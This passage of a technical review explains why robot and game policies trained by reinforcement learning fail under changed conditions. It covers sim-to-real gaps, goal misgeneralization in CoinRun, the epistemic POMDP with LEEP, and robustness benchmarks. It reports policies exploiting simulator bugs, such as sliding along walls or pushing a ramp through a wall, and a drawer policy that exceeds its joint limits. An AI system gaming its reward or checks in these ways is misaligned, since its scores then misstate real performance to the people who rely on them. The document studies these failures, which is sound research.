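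Muratore and colleagues also prove that the expected overestimate does not grow, and usually shrinks, as training includes more simulated versions. They assume that the real robot's values come from the same distribution as the simulated ones, so their proof does not cover effects the simulator leaves out.

### Safety margins that earn no reward

Walking further from an edge takes more time, and gripping an object more firmly uses more energy. These margins help only when something goes wrong. If nothing goes wrong in the simulator, they lower the return, and training tends to remove them.

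A motor's spare torque is a similar margin. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that unmodelled battery behaviour matters most when a robot works at the limit of its performance. If a jump needs 95 per cent of the torque available from a full battery, a 10 per cent loss of torque makes it fail. A slower gait that needs 60 per cent would still work, but it would score lower in a simulator that rewards speed and models the battery as always full.

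Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) give indirect evidence in *Sim2Real Predictivity*. They trained nine navigation policies by reinforcement learning in Habitat, an indoor simulator, then tested each one on a small wheeled robot in a room with cardboard obstacles and in a 3D-scanned copy of the same room. A failed run scored 0, and a successful run scored up to 1, with a deduction for taking a longer path than necessary.

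Six of the policies trained with random errors in the robot's movements, three at half the strength of a noise model based on measurements and three at full strength. On the real robot, full-strength noise gave the better score for all three kinds of camera input: 0.74 against 0.59 with depth images, 0.66 against 0.53 with depth estimated from colour images, and 0.44 against 0.33 with colour images alone. Imprecise movement in training favours policies that stay clear of obstacles, which would explain the pattern. But the team did not measure clearance and trained only one policy for each setting. A colour-image policy trained without noise and under different collision rules scored 0.61.

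### Errors in the physics engine

The collision rules in the Habitat simulator allowed a well-documented exploit. By default, a simulated robot that drove into a wall slid along it. The scoring then measured each step as a straight line between the robot's positions before and after it, so a path could appear to cut through the wall. The real robot stopped whenever its bumper touched something.

Kadian and colleagues made 810 runs, half of them on the real robot. With sliding on, nearly all of the nine policies succeeded almost every time in the simulated room, but their success rates on the real robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. Turning sliding off in the simulated tests raised it to 0.844. One policy, trained with sliding and estimated depth, scored 0.80 in simulation with sliding on, 0.44 with it off, and 0.58 on the real robot.

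The paper describes policies that rely on sliding as failing disastrously in the real world, but the three policies trained with sliding averaged 0.61 on the real robot, compared with 0.55 for the six trained without it. The two groups also differed in movement noise, so this does not show that sliding was harmless. The experiment gives stronger evidence that sliding inflated simulated scores than that it reduced real ones. Later navigation work, including *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020), switched sliding off.

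Other exploits depend on finer details of the simulator's physics. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 such stories, describes a 2020 experiment in which two teams of simulated players learned hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. The seekers learned to ride on top of a box, because the simulator let players push themselves along even when off the ground.

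More recently, researchers have replaced hand-written physics with neural networks that predict a robot's next state, and policies can exploit these too. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, rebuilt such a network for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, using up to 200 seconds of recorded walking. Policies trained inside three of the rebuilt networks earned predicted returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, compared with 2.07 for a policy trained inside the original developers' network. In a separate physics simulator, the first three policies fell in every episode, while the fourth fell in 10 per cent. The recordings contained no falls, and the rebuilt networks had predicted falls in at most 0.2 per cent of episodes. Singh used a home-made physics model and no real robot, but the higher predicted returns clearly came from errors in the networks.

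Physics engine errors can also lower a good policy's score. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, studied simulated robots placing objects in thin-walled containers. The engine sometimes calculated that an object overlapped a wall by about two centimetres when the two were not touching, then threw the object out at several metres per second. For one model, 40 of 44 failures on five such tasks involved this error. Correcting a threshold in the engine raised that model's success from 89 to 98 out of 100. Trial-and-error training in the uncorrected engine would have penalised some correct placements.

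### Shortcuts that work throughout training

A policy can also fail when the physics is right, because training rewards it for using any cue that reliably leads to success. Researchers often study this with Procgen, a set of video games that generate their own levels. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) follows the standard test, in which a policy trains on 200 levels of a game and then plays new ones. A drop in score suggests that the policy memorized parts of the training levels. But the new levels come from the same generator, so the test can't reveal a shortcut that works in both sets.

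Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to play the Procgen game CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training. When they changed the level generator to place the coin at random, the policy still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

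The team calls this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the policy keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what the reward was for. The Go2 on Teflon had a different problem, since it could no longer walk reliably. A robot with a misgeneralized goal might walk perfectly to the end of every aisle because that is where the gauges always were in training.

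Later work confirmed the result. In *CoinRun* (2023), a policy trained on 100,000 levels collected the coin in 59.1 per cent of the test levels, only slightly more than a baseline policy's 55.5 per cent. The paper suggests that the difference may come from better avoidance of monsters and lava.

More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2 per cent of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the policy to find them anywhere.

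### Events too rare to change the average

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that maximising average reward can leave a policy relying on a shortcut if the shortcut rarely fails in training. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the shortcut fails in a fraction $\alpha$ of training situations. A policy that always takes the shortcut, and is otherwise optimal, loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If training can stop at any policy whose average return is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible, it can stop at this one whenever $\alpha \le \epsilon$. For example, a tolerance of 1 per cent cannot rule out a shortcut that fails in 0.1 per cent of situations.

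The proof shows that training may produce such a policy. To test whether it does, the team trained policies on three maze games and varied the share of levels in which the shortcut failed from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. In one game, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top-left corner. With levels drawn at random, policies kept going to the corner until about 10 per cent of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was also about 10 per cent in the second game, and about 1 per cent in the third.

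A high penalty can make up for falls being rare, but only if the designer sets it high enough. At a slip rate of 0.1 per cent, the ledge robot falls on one crossing in a hundred, and its average return drops by just 1 point. At a hundred crossings a day, it would fall about once a day. If a fall really did damage worth 10,000 points, the two routes would instead tie at a slip rate of about 0.004 per cent.

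A policy also gets little practice with rare events. An event that occurred once in ten million steps would have come up only about 49 times while the Go2's expert policy was training.

### Equal training scores, different behaviour

Sometimes training gives no basis for choosing between two policies, which machine-learning researchers call underspecification. In another maze game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded a policy for reaching a yellow diagonal line. Going to the yellow object and going to the line earned the same reward. They then tested the policy with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. The reward could not have produced this preference for colour over shape, so it must have come from the network and the training method.

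In the navigation experiment, two policies with nearly equal scores in simulation performed differently on a real robot. With sliding on, the policy that used depth images scored 0.70 in the simulated room and the one that used colour images scored 0.69. On the real robot, they scored 0.64 and 0.44. With sliding off in the simulator, they scored 0.63 and 0.42. The policies had different inputs and training conditions, so they could be expected to differ somewhere, but the test with sliding on did not reveal it.

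Even repeating the same training can give different results. Singh trained at least two policies inside each of 18 modified copies of the developers' network. In four of the 18 copies, only one of the first two policies met the threshold for acceptable walking.

### Blaming the reward or the simulator

It can be argued that reinforcement learning worked correctly in all these cases, because it found a high-scoring policy for the reward and simulator it had, and that engineers should have supplied better ones. Much of this is right, since the same training would choose the detour if the simulator had a 5 per cent slip rate, and changing the levels fixed the failure in CoinRun.

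*Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025) notes that, under specific conditions, the best policy for an imperfect simulator is also the best for the real world. It proposes adjusting the simulator to improve the policy's real-world performance rather than to match real physics.

Dharna and colleagues describe similar exploits outside reinforcement learning, by evolutionary search and by an image-translation network, so any method that searches hard for a high score may find them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) wrote that a reward must capture exactly what the designer wants, but that exploits were less common in training than getting stuck on a poor solution, such as a simulated runner moving along on its back.

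CoinRun, however, had a correct reward, which gave 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. Langosco and colleagues point out that their policy scored poorly on the reward it was trained on, whereas a policy that exploits a bad reward scores highly on it. The training levels never placed the coin away from the right-hand end. A complete specification would therefore have to include the reward, the physics, and every relevant situation, with enough examples of each situation to affect training.

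This has the same problem as listing every edge case in code, because somebody has to know what to include. An engineer who thinks of moving the coin has already foreseen the failure. Fixes also tend to come one at a time. In an early version of the hide-and-seek game, the hiders picked up a wall and ran away with it across an endless floor. The researchers enclosed the playing area and penalized leaving it, but the players then discovered the tricks with the box and the ramp.

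A fix can also create a new loophole. To keep policies away from situations the simulator predicted badly, Singh used a method that subtracts reward when several predictions disagree. In one simulator, this penalty outweighed any reward for walking, and the policy learned to end each episode after a single step. Singh traced part of that simulator's problems to mistakes in how he had trained it.

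Still, specifying a simulator can take much less work than writing code for each case. A single friction setting covers many slippery floors, and the policy learns the responses that a programmer would otherwise have to write. Software can also search for difficult situations that nobody has listed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested algorithms that favour levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible return. In the cheese game, these algorithms worked when only 1 per cent of the original levels exposed the shortcut, while random selection failed at that proportion. But they needed a correct reward in those levels, and they could only search situations the simulator could produce.

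## Why the best policy in every training environment can fail in a new one

Most of the failures in the last section came from a flaw in the training setup, such as a physics engine that let robots slide along walls or a set of levels where the coin never moved. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) showed that a policy can also fail just because training covered a limited number of situations, even when the simulator and the reward are correct and the new situations come from the same source as the training ones.

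### The robot zookeeper

One example is a robot that trains to feed otters in a few zoos and then has to find the otter enclosure in a new one. It can look through the windows of all the enclosures, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo. Or it can use a picture of a hand-drawn map, which always leads it to the otters if it reads the map correctly.

During training the robot sees the same maps so often that it learns to read every one without error. Using the map then works 100 per cent of the time and looking through the windows only 95 per cent, so training favours the map. In a new zoo, the robot may misread a map it has never seen. The map is the better choice only if the robot misreads fewer than 5 per cent of new maps. If it misreads 10 per cent, it would do better to look through the windows.

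The map gives the robot all the information it needs, so nothing is hidden in the usual sense. But the robot hasn't seen enough maps to learn how to read them all. Its training score doesn't show this, because the robot reads every training map perfectly.

### Missing knowledge as a hidden state

Ghosh and colleagues describe this situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, which they call the epistemic POMDP ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge). It works as follows:

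1. Start with a prior, $P(M)$, which gives the probability of each possible environment before training. Each environment $M$ covers every zoo, and includes a complete rule for which enclosure each possible map points to.
2. Use the evidence from training, $D$, to update the prior to a posterior, $P(M \mid D)$. The environments that remain possible agree about the training maps but can disagree about new ones.
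3. At the start of each episode, draw one environment from the posterior and keep it until the episode ends.
4. Show the robot the ordinary state $s$, including the map, but not which environment was drawn. The full state is the pair $(M, s)$, and the robot sees only $s$.

The main result is that a policy's expected return at test time equals its expected return in this construct:

$$J_{\text{test}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

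The two sides are equal because both are the same average over the environments that fit the evidence. The proof assumes that the prior is correct, meaning that the real environment was drawn from $P(M)$. Under that assumption, the policy with the highest return in the epistemic POMDP also performs best, on average, in new situations.

Standard training treats the training zoos as one fully known MDP, and every MDP has a best policy that needs no memory and no randomness. A policy can therefore be optimal in training without ever hedging or changing its approach.

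This differs from the hidden friction described earlier, because a robot without a friction sensor lacks that information during training too. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms*, Rahme's 2022 doctoral thesis, explains that in the epistemic POMDP the robot can see its situation but doesn't know how the environment will behave in it.

### Guessing until the answer is right

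In a second example, a policy must name what is in a picture. A correct answer ends the episode with no penalty, while a wrong one loses 1 point and the policy must guess again. Suppose that, for a new picture, the evidence from training gives three labels probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.9.

A policy that always repeats its first guess loses nothing 60 per cent of the time. Otherwise it stays wrong forever and loses $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$ points, so its average score is $-4.0$. A policy that eliminates each wrong label loses 1 point if the second label is correct and 1.9 points if the third is, which gives

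$$-(0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 1.9) = -0.49$$

Elimination requires memory of earlier guesses. A policy without memory can still choose at random each time. If it picks label $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$, and $p(y)$ is the probability that $y$ is correct, its expected return is

$$J = -\sum_y p(y)\,\frac{1-\pi(y)}{1-\gamma\,(1-\pi(y))}$$

The best such policy picks the three labels about 52, 33 and 15 per cent of the time.

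| Strategy | Uses memory | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the most likely label | No | −4.0 |
| Pick any of the three labels with equal chance | No | −1.67 |
| Pick at random with the best probabilities | No | −1.37 |
| Eliminate wrong labels, most likely first | Yes | −0.49 |

Even guessing labels at random beats repeating the most likely one. Ordinary image classification avoids this problem because it allows only one guess, and the most likely label is always the best single guess. A policy that has learned every training label is right on its first guess, so repetition and elimination score the same on the training pictures, and training does not favor elimination.

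Ghosh and colleagues tested this with FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures in ten categories. They trained a policy on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and allowed it up to 20 guesses per picture. The training data included every possible guess for every picture, so the policy couldn't have failed for lack of exploration. For each new picture, it repeated the same guess at every step, even when it was wrong.

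Two alternative policies matched the DQN policy in training and did better on new pictures. One used the DQN policy's first guess and then guessed at random, while the other ruled out each label that proved wrong. Much of the difference comes from the rules of the task. A policy that misreads a picture loses 20 points if it repeats its guess, about 9 on average if it guesses at random, and at most 9 if it eliminates labels.

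### Why memory helps, and when a second-best action is best

Memory helps because earlier events in an episode are evidence about which environment the robot is in. *MATE* (2026) states formally that when a context such as friction is unobserved, the best action depends on both the current state and the belief about that context. In the guessing task, each wrong answer removes one possibility from that belief.

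The best action on average may not be the best in any one environment. In every possible version of the zoo problem, some correct way to read the maps exists, so looking through the windows is only second-best. Ghosh and colleagues prove this with a simpler case. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be in either of two environments and has three possible actions:

| Action | Reward per step in environment 1 | Reward per step in environment 2 | Average |
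|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| B | −2 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without memory, the robot should wait, even though waiting is not the best action in either environment. A method that only mixes the best policies for the two environments would not find this answer, because neither policy ever waits.

A robot that can observe and remember its rewards can do better than waiting by trying A once, then continuing with whichever action works. With a discount factor of 0.9, this earns 10 points in environment 1 and 7 in environment 2, an average of 8.5. However, if the wrong action lost 200 points instead of 2, the average would be −90.5 and the robot should wait. Trying A is worthwhile only if a mistake loses fewer than 19 points. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general rule, which is to explore when the expected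 benefit of resolving the uncertainty exceeds the expected loss from the action. That loss can be much larger when a mistake, such as stepping off a ledge, might prevent the robot from trying again.

A policy can also be optimal in nearly every possible environment and still be a bad choice. Suppose an action earns 1 point per step with 99 per cent probability and loses 200 with 1 per cent probability. On average it loses 1.01 points per step. A robot that chose at random between this action and doing nothing would lose half as much.

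### Why added noise is not a general cure

Many training methods give a policy extra reward, called an entropy bonus, for being unpredictable. Ghosh and colleagues note that in some goal-reaching tasks, the bonus produces the best memoryless policy for one particular belief about where the goal is. They also prove that it can fail badly in other tasks.

The counterexample is like a building with 20 junctions in a row, where a robot turns left or right at each. Its charger is equally likely to be at the end of the all-left route or the all-right route, and after a wrong route the robot starts again. A robot with no memory and no randomness takes the same route every time, so it has a 50 per cent chance of never finding the charger. The best memoryless policy picks a side at random at the first junction and keeps to that side, which gives it a 50 per cent chance on each attempt. If it also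 has a 10 per cent chance of turning the wrong way at each of the other 19 junctions, that chance falls to about 7 per cent. The robot therefore needs randomness only at the first junction, where it is uncertain which way to go.

Some tasks need neither memory nor randomness. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) distinguishes contexts that call for similar behaviour from those that call for conflicting behaviour. If the same short steps work on every floor a robot might walk on, one memoryless policy can be nearly optimal on all of them. But if a motor might be wired backwards, the same command could turn it in either direction, and a policy that makes progress with one wiring fails with the other. The robot then has to work out the wiring from how it has just moved.

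### LEEP: putting randomness where policies disagree

Ghosh and colleagues turned the theory into a training algorithm called LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP). Since they could not calculate the true posterior for a video game, they approximated it by resampling the training levels. They drew four overlapping sets of levels and trained a separate policy on each, penalizing each one for differing from the combined policy.

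LEEP combines the policies by taking the highest probability that any of the four gives to each action, then rescaling these probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose three policies give "left" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives "right" 0.8. The highest probabilities are 0.9 for left and 0.8 for right, so the combined policy goes left 53 per cent of the time and right 47 per cent. If all four gave "left" 0.9, it would go left 90 per cent of the time. The combined policy has no memory, but it acts more randomly when its members disagree.

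The team trained LEEP and PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm) on 200 levels of each of four Procgen games, adding an entropy bonus to PPO. LEEP scored higher on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same on BigFish. With only 50 Maze levels, PPO's score on new levels fell during training, a decline LEEP avoided, and ended below that of the untrained policy, which acted at random.

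Rahme's thesis gives the test scores after 25 million steps of training. They show a clear lead in Maze and Heist but none in Dodgeball, so any advantage there depends on when the scores are compared:

| Game | PPO | PPO with memory | LEEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.11 | 5.25 | 6.53 |
| Heist | 2.84 | 2.83 | 3.73 |
| BigFish | 3.89 | 2.74 | 4.16 |
| Dodgeball | 1.68 | 1.57 | 1.69 |

Training several policies accounts for part of LEEP's gain over PPO. In Maze, four policies trained without the disagreement penalty beat PPO but did not match LEEP. LEEP's Maze score also rose with the number of policies, from 5.85 with two to 6.53 with four and 6.91 with eight.

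### Memory alone is not enough

Adding memory to a policy did not help by itself, as the "PPO with memory" column shows. Rahme gave PPO a network that summarized the episode so far, and trained that network to identify the current training level. The network was over 99 per cent accurate, but PPO's scores on new levels did not improve. The game image already showed which level the policy was in, so the policy did not need memory to identify the level during training.

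Memory can even help a policy rely on memorized solutions. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) trained a policy with memory on 128 mazes whose walls and goal it could not see. The policy could learn a general way to search, or it could bump into walls until it recognized which of the 128 mazes it was in, then follow the route it had learned for that maze. The trained policy succeeded in 85 per cent of attempts in the training mazes, but only about as often as a random policy in new ones.

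To address this, they trained a separate policy to explore, rewarding it for visiting as many different places as possible. After training on 200 ordinary mazes, this policy scored only 1.7 per cent lower in new mazes than in the training mazes, whereas a policy trained to reach the goal scored 38.8 per cent lower. Their algorithm, ExpGen, also trains several goal-seeking policies, follows them when they agree on an action, and explores when they don't. It solved 83 per cent of new mazes, compared with 66 per cent for the best earlier method.

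ExpGen explores when the policies in its ensemble disagree. In Maze, entering a dead end only wastes time, but ExpGen would need another way to handle disagreement on a robot that could damage itself or hurt someone by exploring.

### Newer evidence from simulated robots

The same reasoning applies to offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't practise in the real environment. Most offline methods are conservative, meaning they penalize actions the recordings don't cover. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) tested an alternative based on the epistemic POMDP. It trained 100 neural-network models of the environment on the same recordings. Each simulated run used one model throughout, and the policy wasn't told which one.

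The first test was a game with two levers. In the recordings, the first lever paid out half the time and the second was never pulled. A sufficiently conservative policy always pulled the first lever. The policy with memory tried the second lever briefly, then settled on whichever lever seemed better. Over 100 pulls, it did slightly worse than the conservative policy when the second lever was bad and much better when the second lever was good.

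On simulated robots, the value of memory depended heavily on the task. The team compared policies that used the whole history of an episode with policies that used only the current state. For the robot hand and the maze, the averages leave out tasks on which the method scored zero:

| Tasks | Whole history | Current state only |
|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, first benchmark | 80.1 | 75.8 |
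| Walking and running, second benchmark | 64.7 | 66.8 |
| Robot hand | 42.2 | 36.4 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 43.2 | 1.3 |

Memory was essential in the maze but made little difference to walking. This may be because much the same gait worked in all 100 models, whereas the maze required the robot to find out which model it was in.

The results support the theory, but they don't show that it should replace caution. Across 33 sets of recordings, the method performed about as well as the leading conservative methods and had the best average score on seven sets. It was weaker when the recordings covered a narrow range of behaviour, ranking among the best on only 3 of 15 such sets. Ni and colleagues suggest bringing back penalties for uncertain actions where safety matters. Their method maximizes average return, so it can choose actions with a small chance of a very bad outcome that a worst-case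 method would avoid.

### How far the argument reaches

Training on enough zoos could bring the zookeeper's error rate on new maps below 5 per cent, and the policy from standard training would then also be the best one for new zoos. Ghosh and colleagues accept that more data and better networks help, but they argue that some errors will remain and that a policy should still behave sensibly when it makes one.

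The argument therefore matters most where training situations are scarce. A simulator can easily draw a new friction value for every episode, so a walking policy can practise on thousands of them. Scanned buildings and recorded demonstrations are much harder to produce, and a robot trained on 200 buildings is closer to the zookeeper's position. The evidence so far comes from games, pictures and simulated robots, so it does not show how much performance real robots lose in this way.

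The argument also depends on the prior. If the prior rules out the real environment, as the Go2's simulator ruled out very slippery floors, test return no longer equals return in the epistemic POMDP. A policy that was optimal for every floor in that simulator and remembered each slip perfectly could still have fallen on Teflon, because it would have treated each slip as evidence for the slipperiest floor it had trained on and chosen its next step accordingly.

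## How much performance policies lose when conditions change

A policy can lose almost none of its performance under one change in conditions and nearly all of it under another. Two simulated benchmarks from 2026 measure this drop across hundreds of changed conditions. One mainly covers policies trained by reinforcement learning, and the other mainly policies that learned from demonstrations. The benchmarks use different tasks and scores, so the performance drops they measure are not directly comparable.

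### Reinforcement learning policies in simulation

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, put 23 training algorithms into one software library and tested the resulting policies under 273 changed conditions. Six of the algorithms are standard, and the other 17 aim to produce policies that cope better with change. The team sorts the changes into six sources:

| Source of shift | What changes | Example |
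|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | How the robot and its surroundings respond to an action | Weaker motors, or a push |
| Observation | What the sensors report | Random noise, or a constant offset |
| Action | The command that reaches the motors | A small error added to each command |
| Reward or cost | The feedback used in training | Noisy or late rewards |
| Latency | The timing of sensing and acting | Commands that take effect a step late |
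| Semantics | The appearance or layout of the task | Different lighting, or a goal in a new place |

A frozen policy does not use rewards, so the team applied reward shifts during training and then tested the policies in normal conditions.

The main comparison covers 20 of the algorithms and 220 conditions, on simulated tasks that include running, moving objects, navigating a maze and driving. The comparison uses four levels of severity. For three legged robots, for example, the team increased and decreased gravity, body dimensions and motor strength by 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent. They trained each algorithm five times from different random starting points (seeds), because repeated training can give different results. They then froze the policies and ran each for 20 episodes in every condition.

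To average across tasks, they converted returns to a common scale:

$$S = 100\,\frac{\bar R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

Here $\bar R$ is the policy's average return. For the legged robots, $R_{\min}$ is the return of a policy that acts at random and $R_{\max}$ is the return of an expert policy, so a score of 50 is halfway between the two. Average scores fell as the changes became more severe. The algorithms designed for robustness beat the standard ones at every level, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe.

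The loss also depended on which part of the control loop changed. Chen and colleagues looked more closely at two of the strongest algorithms on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to keep hopping forwards, and Pusher, an arm that pushes an object to a goal. Changes to the dynamics lowered scores the most on both tasks. Latency also cut Hopper's score by about two-thirds, because a late correction makes the robot fall. Moving the goal by 25 centimetres cut Pusher's score by about a quarter.

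The delays on Hopper were no longer than 16 milliseconds, or two control steps. The lean of a toppling one-metre stick grows by only about 5 per cent in that time. Hopping is harder than balancing a stick, but such a large loss suggests that the policies had learned to rely on their commands taking effect at once. A commercial policy may lose less, because these policies had trained much less than a typical walking policy. Most of the benchmark's simulator-trained policies for these simple robots had between one and five million steps of training, compared with about 490 million for the Go2's expert policy.

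A policy can also keep succeeding at its task while doing something harmful. In a separate test, a simulated arm had to open a drawer under 14 conditions outside its training range. One policy succeeded in 99.6 per cent of episodes, but in every episode it strained the arm's joints at their limits more than allowed.

### Policies trained by imitation

Chen and colleagues also tested a VLA, $\pi_{0.5}$ from the company Physical Intelligence, after training it on demonstrations of two robot arms inserting a battery into a computer mouse. They varied eight conditions in simulation. The model kept 95 per cent of its normal score under the largest change in gravity, but only 33 per cent under the strongest image blur. That blur altered the images by just 13 per cent, while a change in brightness that altered them about seven times as much barely lowered the score.

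These scores measure how closely the arms followed a recorded demonstration, not whether they inserted the battery. An arm could follow most of the recording and still miss the slot by a few millimetres, so some attempts may have failed despite the 95 per cent score.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) measures task success on a wider range of problems. It builds on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer, on which many policies now succeed almost every time. It adds 22 static shifts, which are in place before the robot starts, such as moving the camera or placing a similar-looking object nearby. It also adds 20 runtime shifts, which begin while the robot is working, such as moving the target as the robot reaches for it, cutting off a camera, or making the robot drop what it is carrying.

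The team tested 17 policies on eight tasks, using the weights their developers had released. Not every shift makes sense for every task, which left 335 valid combinations of task and shift. Over six rounds, reviewers watched videos of the changed tasks to check that each was still possible. The team kept the eight test tasks out of the benchmark's own training data, but the released policies may already have been trained on them.

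Success in normal conditions ranged from 63.8 to 98.5 per cent. Static shifts lowered each policy's average by 25.1 to 41.8 percentage points, and runtime shifts lowered it by 16.7 to 32.5. These seven policies show the range:

| Policy | Normal conditions | Static shifts | Runtime shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 68.7 | 81.8 |
| FastWAM | 97.8 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 76.9 |
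| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 93.3 | 66.7 | 73.8 |
| RIPT-VLA | 87.9 | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| OpenVLA | 64.6 | 33.9 | 36.4 |
| $\pi_0$ | 63.8 | 38.6 | 35.3 |

The rankings also changed. In normal conditions, FastWAM ranked second out of 17 and scored 4.5 points higher than $\pi_{0.5}$. It ranked joint tenth under static shifts and scored lower than $\pi_{0.5}$ under both kinds of shift.

Whether FastWAM or $\pi_{0.5}$ is the better choice depends on how often conditions change. If a robot met static shifts like the benchmark's in less than about 29 per cent of its attempts and normal conditions in the rest, FastWAM would succeed more often overall. If the shifts were more frequent than that, $\pi_{0.5}$ would succeed more often.

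A small drop in percentage points can also be a large relative loss. $\pi_0$ had the smallest static drop, at 25.1 points, but this was 39 per cent of its original success rate. MolmoAct2 dropped by 26.0 points, only 27 per cent of its original rate.

### Which changes matter most

Averages hide some complete failures. $\pi_{0.5}$ never succeeded at any of the tasks when the camera's position or calibration was slightly off from the start. It succeeded in about 92 per cent of attempts when the images had faults such as noise, compression or blur, while FastWAM succeeded in only about 10 per cent with the same faults.

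The 92 per cent seems to conflict with the battery test, where blur reduced $\pi_{0.5}$'s performance more than any change in gravity did. The two benchmarks differed in their tasks, blur strength and scoring, and inserting a battery probably requires more visual detail than putting a carton in a basket. One result is not enough to show that a model is sensitive to blur in general.

Timing was a more consistent weakness. One static shift in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* adds a fixed delay or changes how often the policy acts or replans. Under this shift, 15 of the 17 policies succeeded in at most 5 per cent of attempts, while LingBot-VA reached 86.7 per cent and X-VLA 71.7 per cent. A temporary delay did much less harm, lowering success by between 6 and 18 points for the five policies the team studied in more detail.

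The same kind of change can be easier or harder for a policy depending on when it happens. LingBot-VA succeeded in 6.3 per cent of attempts when the camera was out of position from the start, but in 60.8 per cent when the camera moved partway through. However, it did better when the container or surface that receives the object was in a new place from the start (56.7 per cent) than when it moved during the task (29.2 per cent). A test that includes only changes present from the start would therefore give a poor estimate of how well a policy handles changes during a task.

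Rewording the instruction caused little trouble, and every policy still succeeded in at least 46 per cent of attempts. This may be because the policies ignored the instruction rather than understood the new wording, since models made almost the same movements when the team replaced it with meaningless text. In other cases, models reached for an object's usual position after it had moved, or made grasping motions when the object was no longer there. These failures resemble that of the CoinRun policy that ran to the end of the level without the coin, although the team says they do not prove memorization.

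### Live and frozen camera images

When something moves during a task, a policy may fail because it makes no use of the new images or because it responds to them badly. To investigate, the *LIBERO-Pro2.0* team ran five policies with live images and again with the image frozen just before the change. The freeze lasted for an eighth of the steps that the policy normally needed to finish the task. Freezing the image can do harm by itself, so the team also made both kinds of run with no change to the scene. They then calculated

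$$G = (L_{\text{shift}} - F_{\text{shift}}) - (L_{\text{normal}} - F_{\text{normal}})$$

where $L$ is the success rate with live images and $F$ is the success rate with frozen ones.

All five policies had a negative average, from −4.1 points for $\pi_{0.5}$ to −19.8 for OpenVLA-OFT. A negative number means that live images helped less during a shift than in normal conditions. It does not mean that they did harm. When the target object moved, for example, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 5.4 per cent of attempts with live images and never with frozen ones. In normal conditions, its rates were 97.1 and 45.6 per cent. Its score was therefore

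$$(5.4 - 0) - (97.1 - 45.6) = -46.1$$

Live images helped OpenVLA-OFT here, but with a success rate of only 5.4 per cent, it could not have scored higher than −46.1, regardless of its results with frozen images. The measure therefore reflects both how hard the shift was and how well the policy used its camera.

Four of the five policies succeeded more often with frozen images than with live ones when a camera moved, when a camera cut out and when an obstacle appeared on the robot's path. In the two camera tests, this is because the frozen image was a good one from before the fault. The obstacle result is harder to explain. Cosmos Policy succeeded in 50.0 per cent of attempts with frozen images but only 9.0 per cent with live ones, so seeing the obstacle may have disrupted its behaviour more than the obstacle itself did.

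Live images helped most after the robot dropped an object. $\pi_{0.5}$ then succeeded in 65.3 per cent of attempts with live images and 19.4 per cent with frozen ones, for a score of +40.7.

### Is reinforcement learning the cause?

Policies trained by imitation also perform worse when conditions change. Agia's Stanford doctoral thesis, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), lists distribution shift and compounding errors among the main problems for learned manipulation policies, which have so far achieved their best results by learning from demonstrations. Almost all the policies tested in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* were trained mainly on demonstrations, and every policy lost at least a sixth of its success rate under both kinds of shift.

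Unlike the other policies, RIPT-VLA was trained with reinforcement learning after imitation. It was about as robust as the average policy, losing 33.1 points under static shifts and 27.8 under runtime shifts, compared with averages of 32.1 and 26.5 for all 17 policies. The benchmark does not compare RIPT-VLA with the same policy before reinforcement learning, so these results don't isolate the effect of that stage.

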